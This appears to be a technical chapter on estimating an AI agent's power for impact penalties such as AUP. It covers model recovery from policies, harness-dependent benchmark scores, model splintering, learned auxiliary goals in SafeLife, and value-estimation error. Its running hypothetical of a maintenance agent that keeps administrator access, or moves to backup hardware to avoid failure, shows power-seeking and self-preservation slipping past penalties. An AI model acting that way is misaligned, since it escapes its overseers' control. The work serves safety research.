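With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a true transition probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.075. This bound is much less useful for rare transitions. For a probability of 0.01 it is 0.015, so the estimate could be 0, as it could for any probability below about 0.022. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent needn't learn some low-probability transitions at all.

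The theorem doesn't cover agents that only care about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all immediate goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about those probabilities. This exception matters little for power, which mostly concerns what an agent can do over many steps.

They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the method can work even with agents that fail completely on some goals, at least in very small environments.

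The theorem is mostly bad news for a penalty computed from a separate, explicit model. It guarantees that a capable policy contains good information, but the explicit model can still be arbitrarily wrong. As the policy gets better at long tasks, it must contain more information, so the gap between the two grows if the explicit model doesn't improve at the same rate.

The proof by Richens and colleagues requires an agent to be competent only on a small set of simple goals, but an accurate transition model is enough, in principle, to plan for any goal. An agent that has learned to maintain servers may therefore already have the knowledge it would need to achieve an auxiliary goal on which nobody trained it. They add that the policy encodes the model but may not use it for planning, so the agent might not be able to act on that knowledge.

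A designer could use the theorem to recover the transition probabilities implied by the agent's policy and compare them with the explicit model. If the policy's choices imply that administrator access opens the second network with a probability near 1, and the explicit model gives a probability of 0, the penalty is missing this ability. An outside auditor could run the same check without access to the agent's weights, because it only requires giving the agent goals and watching what it does. A variant of the theorem recovers the agent's own beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts almost consistently with them.

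There are several obstacles:

- The tester can only ask about states and actions that she has thought to list, and the second network may not be on her list either.

- The theorem requires that the agent can always get back to where it was. That rules out being shut down for good, which is one of the events that a power penalty most needs to get right.

- The method can underestimate an agent that knows a lot but plans badly. Richens and colleagues say that examining the agent's internal activations may do better in that case.

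- The tester has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of a goal and a world model, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions.

### Checking one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues object to the assumption that an agent has one failure rate for all goals. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1, its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently long goal. This weakens the earlier paper's claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if *n* is large enough. The claim is true, but such an agent won't satisfy the claim's condition at every depth.

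Their alternative is to certify transitions individually. The tester chooses one transition and gives the agent a series of either-or goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, the transition is certified, and the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

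for δ below 0.5. Lu and colleagues report that at a depth of 100 this brings the guaranteed error down from 5.31% to 0.67%. The comparison is a little generous to the new bound. Richens and colleagues also show that the error shrinks like 1/*n* when the agent is nearly perfect, and the second term in the new bound doesn't shrink with *n* at all. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound never drops below 0.031, and the old one becomes tighter at a depth of about 530.

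In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

A certificate is good evidence that the agent knows what a transition does, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the agent may have planned badly with a correct model. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions. A power estimate that counted only certified transitions would therefore be a lower bound on what the agent can do, while a penalty needs an estimate of the upper end. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. The tester needs outside information to tell the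 two models apart.

The certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data. If the company doesn't know that administrator access opens a second network, it has no true probability to compare with and probably no reason to test that transition.

### The same model in two set-ups

Whether an agent can act on what it knows depends partly on its harness, the program that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses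 long conversations. The test with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

The difference doesn't seem to come from more reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

Developers can be surprised by this too. OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's later improvement to retained reasoning and compaction, the same two features. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats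 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run. This is nearly a fivefold increase, so OpenAI's "tripled" presumably starts from a different baseline. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that are open to every API user but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

If we treat the benchmark score as the attainable utility of an auxiliary goal, solving games of this kind, then an agent that moved itself from the standard harness to the adapter would raise that utility from 62.7 to 99.9, and the penalty should be 37.2 / 62.7, or 0.59, times λ. An estimator that had only seen the agent in the standard harness would have no basis for expecting a change, and could easily put the penalty at 0. This is only an illustration, since a score on a set of games is very different from power over a company's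 network. But the agent's weights were the same in both runs, so an estimate of the weights' abilities is incomplete if it doesn't specify a harness.

Asking the model to predict its own abilities has the same problem, because the right answer depends on a setup that the model may never have run in.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra therefore built a world model during the run, which an estimator finished before the run could not contain. The adapter stores part of the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read.

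### When the agent's concepts change

Learning can close these gaps. Once the maintenance agent has found the second network, its model contains everything it needs to estimate the value of the access correctly. But learning can also change the concepts the designer used to define the auxiliary goal.

The company's auxiliary goal is to keep control of "the network". The model contained only one network when the designer wrote that, but it now contains two, so the goal can reasonably be extended in at least two ways. If "the network" still means the first one, keeping the access is worth 11, the penalty is 0.10 and the agent keeps the access. If it means every network that the access opens, keeping the access is worth 16, the penalty is 0.60 and the agent gives it back. Both readings fit everything the designer specified, and they give the same result in every situation that the old model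 could represent. The measured power can therefore still be 11, even though the agent's knowledge of the world is now complete.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. It can cause the drift that Naiff and Goel warn about, and they note that it happens to people too. Someone who loses their religious faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as a serious act, although the act hasn't changed.

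Measures without auxiliary goals also have a version of this problem. Suppose a designer computes empowerment over the states in the agent's learned model, and the agent can reach eight of them, so its empowerment is 3 bits. The agent then learns to distinguish two variants of each state and discovers that its actions have been determining the variant all along. It can now reach 16 distinguishable states, so its measured empowerment rises to 4 bits even if its real abilities have not changed.

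Naiff and Goel suggest teaching a system about impact only after it has a world model, for example by training a separate classifier on human judgements of which actions have a large impact. The classifier wouldn't change the world model, so learning about impact wouldn't itself cause any splintering. That helps with a system whose world model stays fixed after training, but the maintenance agent discovers the second network on the job, after any such training is over.

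Splintering also complicates the plan to recover a model from the policy and compare it with the explicit one, because the comparison assumes that both models divide the world into the same states. Levine asks whose concepts a recovered model uses, and whether a different kind of mind could divide the world in ways that people have no words for. As a first answer, he describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. If those conditions held for an agent and its designer, a goal written in the designer's concepts would have a counterpart in the agent's.

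## Auxiliary goals built from learned features

A goal written in the designer's concepts may not carry over to the agent's, so a designer might instead build the goal from features a network has learned. In their SafeLife study, Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the game's screen into a single number and used that number as the auxiliary goal.

Hand-written auxiliary goals would have defeated the purpose of SafeLife, which tests whether an agent avoids damage that nobody has told it about. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and fragile green patterns that earn it nothing lie in its way. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) score side effects by the damage to the green cells, and they regard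 it as cheating to penalise that damage during training. A designer can't list every possible side effect, so an agent that avoids the listed ones may still cause others. Abilities are just as hard to list, as the maintenance agent's second network showed.

Uniformly random goals need no list, but they fail in large worlds. In the 2019 grids, Turner and colleagues gave every state its own random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent explored for thousands of episodes, enough to visit every state many times. That is impossible in SafeLife, where almost every state an agent visits in levels with random events is new. Because the rewards are independent, a network can't predict an unfamiliar state's reward from those it has seen, so its best estimate is the average, 0.5. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, a reward of 0.5 per step adds up to a discounted total of 16.7 whatever the agent does. The estimated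 penalty for any action that doesn't end the episode would then be zero.

Researchers still use uniformly random goals in tiny worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used them on a 7-by-5 grid where vats stood between the agent and its target. On the basic level, 99.5% of the vats stayed intact with the penalty and 3.8% without it. The penalty counts losses of ability but not gains.

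### From a game screen to a goal

An autoencoder consists of two networks that train together. The encoder compresses an observation into a few numbers, called latent features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the observation from them. The variational version, which Turner and colleagues used, adds some randomness to the features during training, so that similar observations end up with similar features. If *E(s)* is the list of *Z* features that the encoder produces for state *s*, each auxiliary goal is a weighted sum of them:

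$$R_i(s)=\phi_i\cdot E(s)$$

The weights in $\phi_i$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. By default, *Z* was 1 and there was one goal, so the auxiliary reward was the encoder's output.

The procedure took five million steps:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random in eight training levels. The autoencoder then trained on the screens from this period, after a program had shrunk them and reduced their colours to brightness values.

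2. For the next million steps, the agent pursued only the auxiliary goal, and the Q-network learned how much of the encoder's output each action could bring.

3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty, while the Q-network stayed fixed. λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 over this phase, because a heavy penalty at the start could teach the agent to do nothing.

The method doesn't require anyone to know what the encoder's number represents.

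### How much the features contributed

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They also tried an auxiliary goal that takes less computation, a random projection, which replaces the autoencoder with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen. This roughly amounts to rewarding brightness in some places more than others.

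| Task | Side effects with the encoder, relative to no penalty | Task reward with the encoder, relative to no penalty | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easiest) | 27.8% | higher | worse than the encoder on both measures |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | similar | no better than no penalty |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | slightly worse than the encoder on both measures |
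| Build patterns near random spawners | 39% | 111% | conflicting reports |

Turner and colleagues contradict themselves about the projection in the last task. They write that it did "extremely poorly", but also that it matched the encoder's reward and removed 48% of the side effects. They repeat the favourable result in their discussion, and it is probably the correct one.

They suggest that the encoder did better elsewhere because it gives the goal more structure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the listed λ for the projection is 0.001, while the encoder's λ rose to 0.1. The SafeLife penalty also isn't divided by a scaling term, and a sum over many pixels may be far larger than the encoder's output. The projection's penalty could therefore have been too weak or too strong, whatever the quality of its features.

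A separate set of runs on the same task with the same default settings also did not reproduce the headline figure of 27.8%, as the encoder left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues' plots suggest that the results depend heavily on which random levels the agent trains on. In two of the tasks without spawners, a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more damage than the encoder did, though that agent earned less reward.

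On the easiest task, Turner and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 latent features, and for most settings side effects rose with the number of features. Their training curves show that agents had more trouble learning the higher-dimensional goals, which presumably made the Q-networks less accurate. However, when every episode took place in a new level, 16 features showed the potential to cut side effects substantially without lowering reward, whereas with one feature the reward fell as the number of levels grew. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number can't summarise so many levels. A deployed agent is more like an agent that always faces new levels than one that keeps returning to the same eight.

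Adding auxiliary goals didn't help either, although it had in the 2019 grids. Four or eight goals did worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. This may be partly because the extra goals were duplicates. If *Z* stayed at its default of 1 in these runs, as their description implies, every goal was the same feature, and using eight goals meant training eight Q-networks for one goal, each with its own errors. Goals drawn from many features would vary more, but they would still be similar. Because all the weights are positive, two random goals over 64 features have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

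If abilities are linked, as Turner and colleagues suspected in 2019, almost any feature would detect destruction, which would explain why a single goal was enough. The SafeLife score can't show whether almost any feature would also detect gains in ability, because it counts only changes to green cells. These experiments also had nothing like the off-switch that the agent in the 2019 grids could disable.

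### A power gain that the feature misses

Suppose the maintenance agent observes a status page with 100 lights, one for each server, and a flag that shows whether the agent has administrator access. During random exploration, whole racks of servers go up and down together. The agent never enters a valid login, so the flag is always 0. The decoder can reproduce the flag by always outputting 0, so encoding it would not reduce the reconstruction error. With only one latent feature, the encoder will learn something close to the share of servers that are running, because that number predicts most of the page.

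The company now uses this feature as the auxiliary goal. One server out of 100 is faulty, and the task rewards are the same as before, with λ = 1. The last column repeats the scores from the original example, in which the auxiliary goal was control of the network.

| Action | Feature | Penalty from the feature | Score | Score with the network goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
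| Repair and return access | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Repair and keep access | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

The feature is 1.00 whether or not the agent keeps its access, so both repairs have the same penalty and the agent keeps the access. Raising λ doesn't help, because it lowers both scores equally. Above a λ of about 139 the agent stops making repairs, and no value of λ makes it hand the access back. All the attainable utilities in this example are exact, so a better Q-network wouldn't help either.

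A few successful logins during exploration would change little. If the flag were 1 in one observation out of a thousand, its variance would be about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a light that is on half the time, so an encoder that can keep only one number would lose almost nothing by ignoring the flag. Random exploration also rarely reaches a login, or anything else that takes several correct steps in a row. A SafeLife agent has nine actions, so a particular sequence of eight has a 1 in 43 million chance of occurring starting at any given step. Only about one in 430 exploration phases of 100,000 steps would contain it.

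Processing the screen also removes information. Two cells with different colours but the same brightness give the encoder the same input, while the policy learned from the game's internal representation, which includes each cell's type. The policy could therefore learn to exploit differences that the auxiliary goal didn't contain.

Q-values compensate for some of this because they measure how high the agent could push a feature later, not just its present level. If administrator access let the agent start servers that it couldn't otherwise start, the attainable share and the penalty would both rise as soon as it got access. In the example, though, the agent can already get every server running without it. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' forum post about the study suggested dropping the Q-values and comparing the encoded next states directly, but doubted that this would work in SafeLife,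 where effects take time to unfold. It would work even less well for power, since an agent can hold an ability for a long time before using it changes anything on the screen.

Because the weights are positive, the goals also miss some kinds of power. A goal that rewards a high share of running servers gives no credit for the ability to shut them all down, though most people would call that power over the network. A designer could catch this case by adding the reverse of each feature as a second goal, here the share of servers that are down. This requires one more Q-network per feature and still misses any ability that affects neither goal.

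The theory behind AUP doesn't rule out such gaps. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, with each trip taking at most *k* steps, then its attainable utility for any reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

For five steps and γ = 0.97, this upper limit is 4.7 out of a possible 33.3, so the penalty is small for changes that the agent can easily reverse. Irreversible changes have no corresponding lower limit, and their penalty can be zero if they don't affect the value the agent can attain on the auxiliary goal.

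### Work since 2020

Few researchers have followed up on learned auxiliary goals. Turner's 2022 thesis reprints the SafeLife study but doesn't resolve its open questions, including why one auxiliary goal works well and more than two work poorly. Nobody appears to have published an impact penalty for language-model agents that uses learned latent goals. The closest method is Overman and Bayati's, which keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline action but replaces the Q-values with scores from outside evaluators, such as smaller language models.

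Overman and Bayati's method can still fail if its features are blind to a harm. They show that any λ of at least *B*/κ prevents harm if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ and no action's advantage over the baseline is greater than *B*. In the table above, the feature doesn't distinguish the two repairs, so if the baseline repaired the server and returned the access, keeping the access would have zero penalty and no λ would be large enough to prevent it. Overman and Bayati exclude this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero.

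A forward-backward representation is a pair of networks that train once, without any reward, and can then approximate Q-values for any chosen reward function. Research on these representations isn't about penalties, but AUP could use one to measure thousands of auxiliary goals without a million training steps for each. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the errors in the optimal Q-values are arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

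The method turns each reward function into a code, a short list of numbers, and calculates all the Q-values from it. If the list is shorter than the number of state-action pairs, some nonzero reward functions must have a code of all zeros. The estimated Q-values for such a goal are zero for every action, so its penalty is zero too. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand makes the true Q-values a thousand times larger but leaves the estimates at zero. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that goals related to power are among the badly represented ones. Zheng and colleagues also propose a version that trains more reliably because it learns the values of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. This is a drawback for a power penalty, because attainable utility depends on the best policy, which may be far better.

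A more direct approach is to train the features to represent what the agent can reach. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) observes that a world model trained only to predict can place two states close together in its latent space even when the agent can't get from one to the other. It adds a training objective that teaches the model whether a state is attainable within a limited number of actions. This is much closer to what a power penalty needs than the ability to reconstruct a screen. But the labels for this objective come from recorded trajectories, which the paper acknowledges only approximate what is attainable. If no recorded trajectory goes through administrator access, the labels contain no examples of what that access makes reachable.

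## How errors in value estimates change the penalty

Even if an auxiliary goal covers the right abilities, the agent has to learn the goal's Q-values from limited data, and it never learns them exactly. In the maintenance example, the score for repairing the server and keeping the access is

$$1.4-\frac{\hat Q(\text{keep access})-10}{10}$$

if the estimate for waiting is exactly 10. The score for returning the access is 0.95, so keeping the access wins once its estimate drops below 14.5. The true value is 16, which means that an underestimate of 1.5, or about 9%, is enough to change the agent's choice.

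The tolerance depends on which estimates are wrong:

| Error in the estimates | Score for returning access | Score for keeping access | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.80 | Return |
| Keeping access 1.6 too low | 0.95 | 0.96 | Keep |
| Waiting 1.1 too high | 0.95 | 0.96 | Keep |
| All three values 1.6 too high | 0.96 | 0.88 | Return |
| All three values 4 too high | 0.96 | 0.97 | Keep |
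| All three values 20% too high | 0.95 | 0.80 | Return |

The penalties are most sensitive to the value of waiting, because it appears in the numerator and denominator of every penalty. Overestimating it by just over 1 changes the agent's choice. Overestimating all three values by the same amount leaves the numerators unchanged but increases the denominators, so every penalty shrinks, and the agent keeps the access once the overestimate passes 3.75. If all three values are wrong by the same factor, the penalties don't change.

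Write *e(a)* for the error in an action's estimate, $\hat Q(a)-Q(a)$. For each auxiliary goal, the numerator of the penalty is off by at most

$$|e(a)-e(\varnothing)|\ \le\ |e(a)|+|e(\varnothing)|$$

The convergence proof by Turner and colleagues uses the larger of these two limits. The smaller one depends only on the difference between the two errors, so shared errors matter less.

Their proof also limits the error in the whole fraction. If the numerator and the scale are each within ε of the truth, the fraction is off by at most

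$$\frac{B}{C}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{C-\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is the smallest true scale and *B* is the largest true sum of scale and numerator. In the maintenance example, *C* is 10 and *B* is 16, so errors of 1.5 can move a penalty by up to 0.28. The limit grows quickly as the scale shrinks. Suppose waiting is worth only 1, the true penalty is 0.60, and ε is 0.5. The estimated penalty could then be anything from 0.07 to 2.2, while the same ε at a scale of 10 gives a range of 0.52 to 0.68. The scale is small when the agent can achieve little by doing nothing, for example because it is about to be shut down. So the penalty is least reliable in a situation where designers particularly want it to work.

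### Noise and the absolute value

If the estimates for an action and for doing nothing have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to 0.45. A single Q-network usually produces both estimates, so their errors are probably correlated when the two options lead to similar states. An action that gives the agent a lot of new power leads to a very different state from doing nothing, so the errors are less likely to cancel.

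Suppose the estimated difference is right on average but has normally distributed noise. The penalty takes its absolute value, which is no longer right on average. For a true difference μ and noise with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}+\mu\left[1-2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\right]$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below its argument. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is 0.70 + 0.19, or about 0.90. A true gain of 0.5 therefore looks like 0.90 on average, because noise that pushes the difference below zero counts as a change in the other direction. If the action changes nothing, the average is still 0.80. A true gain of 6 stays at 6.00, since noise of this size almost never reverses its sign.

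Noise therefore increases small penalties and leaves large ones unchanged. In the maintenance example, the average penalty for returning the access rises from 0.05 to 0.09, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11. Once σ passes about 2.5, keeping the access has the higher average score, even though the estimated differences are unbiased.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, because the formula subtracts the same number from itself. Any other action gets a penalty from noise in the value estimates alone. With a scale of 10, σ = 1 and λ = 1, the average penalty for a harmless step is 0.08. A task that takes 13 harmless steps would then have an average total penalty greater than its reward of 1, so the agent would be better off doing nothing. A designer might respond by reducing λ, but that would also weaken the penalty for real gains in power.

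The averages apply to an agent whose estimates keep fluctuating as it learns, or one that visits many states with separate errors. An agent that makes a single decision with a frozen estimator has one fixed error. If only its estimate of the value of keeping the access is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, that estimate will fall below 14.5 in about 7% of training runs.

Adding auxiliary goals doesn't remove the inflation, because each goal's absolute difference is too high on average, and so is their mean. Averaging several independent estimates of the same Q-values before taking the absolute value reduces it. With four estimates, σ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the average absolute difference for a true gain of 0.5 falls from 0.90 to 0.58. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the estimates share.

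### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning itself tends to overestimate values, because each update uses the highest stored estimate for the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to have a positive error. If five actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate will be too high by 1.16σ on average.

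The bias then feeds on itself, because the next update starts from the inflated value. If every state has five equally good actions and the noise is fresh each time, the bias *b* settles where

$$b=\gamma\,(b+1.16\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{1.16\,\gamma\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.996, this is about 290σ, so noise of 0.01 raises every Q-value by about 2.9. The bias is usually smaller in practice. If one action is clearly better than the rest, it will have the highest estimate despite the noise, and there is little bias.

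The effect of overestimated values on the penalty depends on where the bias is. If the bias is the same everywhere, it cancels in the numerator but makes the scale too large, which lowers every penalty. The SafeLife version of AUP has no scale, so a uniform bias wouldn't affect it. If the agent has more options or noisier estimates after gaining access, the bias raises the estimate for keeping the access, and the penalty is too high. If the noise is worse after waiting, the penalty is too low, and in the maintenance example an excess of about 1 is enough to change the agent's choice. A designer therefore can't assume that overestimating values makes the agent more cautious. A similar selection effect occurs when the agent compares its own actions, because it favours those whose penalties are too low.

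The same problem affects measures that take a minimum. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over a teammate as the most it could reduce the teammate's return by changing its action for a single step. In one of the paper's games, a player can earn 3 by a method that lets its teammate cut its earnings to 0, or 2 by a method that gives its teammate no power over it. The player's score is its earnings minus λ times its teammate's power over it, so it should choose the second method whenever λ is above 1/3.

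Li and Dennis don't analyse estimation error, but it would distort this measure too. Suppose the player's estimates for its teammate's three possible actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the three true values are equal, the lowest estimate will be about 0.85 too low on average, so the safe method will appear to give the teammate 0.85 units of power. The player would then need a λ of about 0.46 to prefer the safe method.

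### An artefact of learning while acting

How an agent uses its Q-values can matter as much as their accuracy. In an early version of the 2019 grid experiments, an AUP agent with one impact budget interfered with a person who wanted to eat some sushi. Turner suspected the cause was online learning, in which the agent learned the auxiliary Q-values and its task policy at the same time. Planning agents that used the same learned Q-values and the same budget consistently behaved well. Turner later reported that his suspicion was correct and updated the paper.

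This can happen when a stored penalty is out of date. At each step, the published algorithm updates the entries for one state and one action, both in the auxiliary tables and in the table of penalised scores. Suppose the maintenance agent estimated the value of waiting at 13 when it last kept the access. The penalty was then 3/13, or 0.23, and the agent stored a score of 1.17. If it later learns that waiting is worth only 10, the penalty should be 0.60, but the stored score stays at 1.17 until the agent keeps the access again. A planning agent would get 0.60 straight away because it recalculates the penalty from the current table each time.

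The result comes from one small world, but it means that when an AUP agent behaves badly during online learning, its final Q-values aren't necessarily bad. In the updated experiments, Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents the auxiliary Q-values that the agent without a model had learned, so the comparison between designs doesn't depend on separate training runs.

### How model errors build up over time

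When an agent calculates values from a world model, small errors accumulate over the many steps it has to predict. The simulation lemma, the standard result on this, bounds how far a policy's value in a learned model can be from its true value.

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the model gets all the rewards right. Suppose also that, for any state and action, the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones add up to at most ε. This sum, the L1 distance, counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model adds it and once where the model removes it. The model therefore misplaces at most ε/2 of the probability at each step.

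Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Values lie between 0 and 100, so misplacing 0.005 of the probability once changes a value by at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100, or 0.495. The same can happen at the next step, discounted by 0.99, and so on. If Δ is the largest possible error, then

$$\Delta\le 0.495+0.99\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le 49.5$$

A model that misplaces 0.5% of the probability at each step could therefore give value estimates that are off by about half the range of possible values. In general, the limit on this error is $\gamma\varepsilon/2(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that errors in predicted rewards have a much smaller effect. An error of 0.01 in every reward adds at most 1 to the limit of 49.5.

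The true worst case is smaller. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, the recursion counts some probability more than once, since probability that the model has already sent to the wrong place can't go wrong a second time. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which is at least (1 − ε/2) to the power *t* after *t* steps. With exact rewards, the largest error is then

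$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 33.1, and a simple example reaches it. In the real world, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 100. In the model, the agent has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and staying there, so the model's value is 66.9.

The two limits for ε = 0.01 at the discount factors used so far are:

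| γ | Highest possible value | Classic limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Share of highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 0.97 (SafeLife) | 33.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 33% |
| 0.996 (2019 grids) | 250 | 311 | 139 | 55% |

In the last row, the classic limit exceeds the highest possible value, so it says nothing.

The limits apply to any fixed policy, so they also apply to the best attainable value, which is a maximum over policies. At γ = 0.99, measured power for one goal can differ from the true maximum by up to 33.1. The value of the agent's plan in the model can differ by up to the same amount from what the plan would actually achieve. Lobel and Parr show that this plan falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the limit, or 66.2.

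An error of this kind can completely hide a gain in power. Suppose the auxiliary goal rewards the agent for every step it stays switched on, and the agent's current hardware has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 66.9. The agent has one chance to move itself to backup hardware that never fails, and moving is worth 100. The true penalty for moving is (100 − 66.9) / 66.9, or about 0.5. If the backup hardware has the same failure rate as the current hardware in the agent's model, the estimated penalty is 0.

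Ruling out a 0.5% failure rate on the backup hardware with 95% confidence would take about 600 steps without a failure. Unless someone else has records from that hardware, the agent could collect this evidence only by running on the hardware that the penalty is supposed to discourage it from taking.

As with missing actions, an error does the most harm when it affects only one option. Such errors are likely because the agent's data mostly comes from its usual surroundings, not from places it can reach only by gaining power.

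A designer could shorten the horizon to limit the build-up of error, but the penalty would then miss abilities that take longer to use. In their grid with the crate, Turner and colleagues found that at low discount factors γ, the auxiliary Q-values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that simply moving had a large penalty. Performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, which they attribute to the growing number of samples needed to learn the auxiliary Q-values. A designer could instead make the model more accurate where it matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change the model's learning objective instead of looking for a better analysis of the error.

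### When a small error reverses a choice

These limits suggest that a sufficiently accurate model would be safe to use, but no fixed level of accuracy is enough for every decision. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove this with a two-step task. The agent chooses between two actions and then receives a reward if it has reached a good state. For any small ε, the probabilities of reaching that state are:

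| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε/2 |
| Learned model | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε/2 |

The model's estimate is exact for A and off by only ε for B, but it ranks B above A when A should rank higher. With ε = 0.002, the model estimates B's chance at 50.1% when the true chance is 49.9%.

Zhu and colleagues describe a model that always predicts the wrong next state but gives every policy exactly the right value, because it is wrong about a detail that never affects the reward. Average prediction accuracy therefore can't show whether a model is good enough for a given choice. That depends on how large the errors in the relevant values are compared with the difference in value between the options.

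In the two-step task, the wrong choice does little harm, since the agent loses at most ε/2 of the reward. With a power penalty, the wrong choice can do much more harm, because two actions with nearly equal scores may differ greatly in power. If λ in the maintenance example is 0.73, returning the access scores 0.9635 and keeping it scores 0.9620. Underestimating the value of keeping the access by 0.03, or 0.2%, makes keeping it score higher. This mistake lowers the agent's true score by only 0.0015, but it leaves the company with an agent whose power gain is 6 instead of 0.5.

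Zhu and colleagues propose accepting a change suggested by a model only if its predicted advantage exceeds a limit on the error in that comparison. In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 decisions. In another test, a separate world model proposed revisions to the tool calls of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. On one benchmark, accepting every revision cut the success rate from 69.1% to 22.5%, while accepting only those that passed the check raised it to 78.1%. On the other two benchmarks, accepting every revision helped slightly, so the damage from an unreliable model varies a lot with the task.

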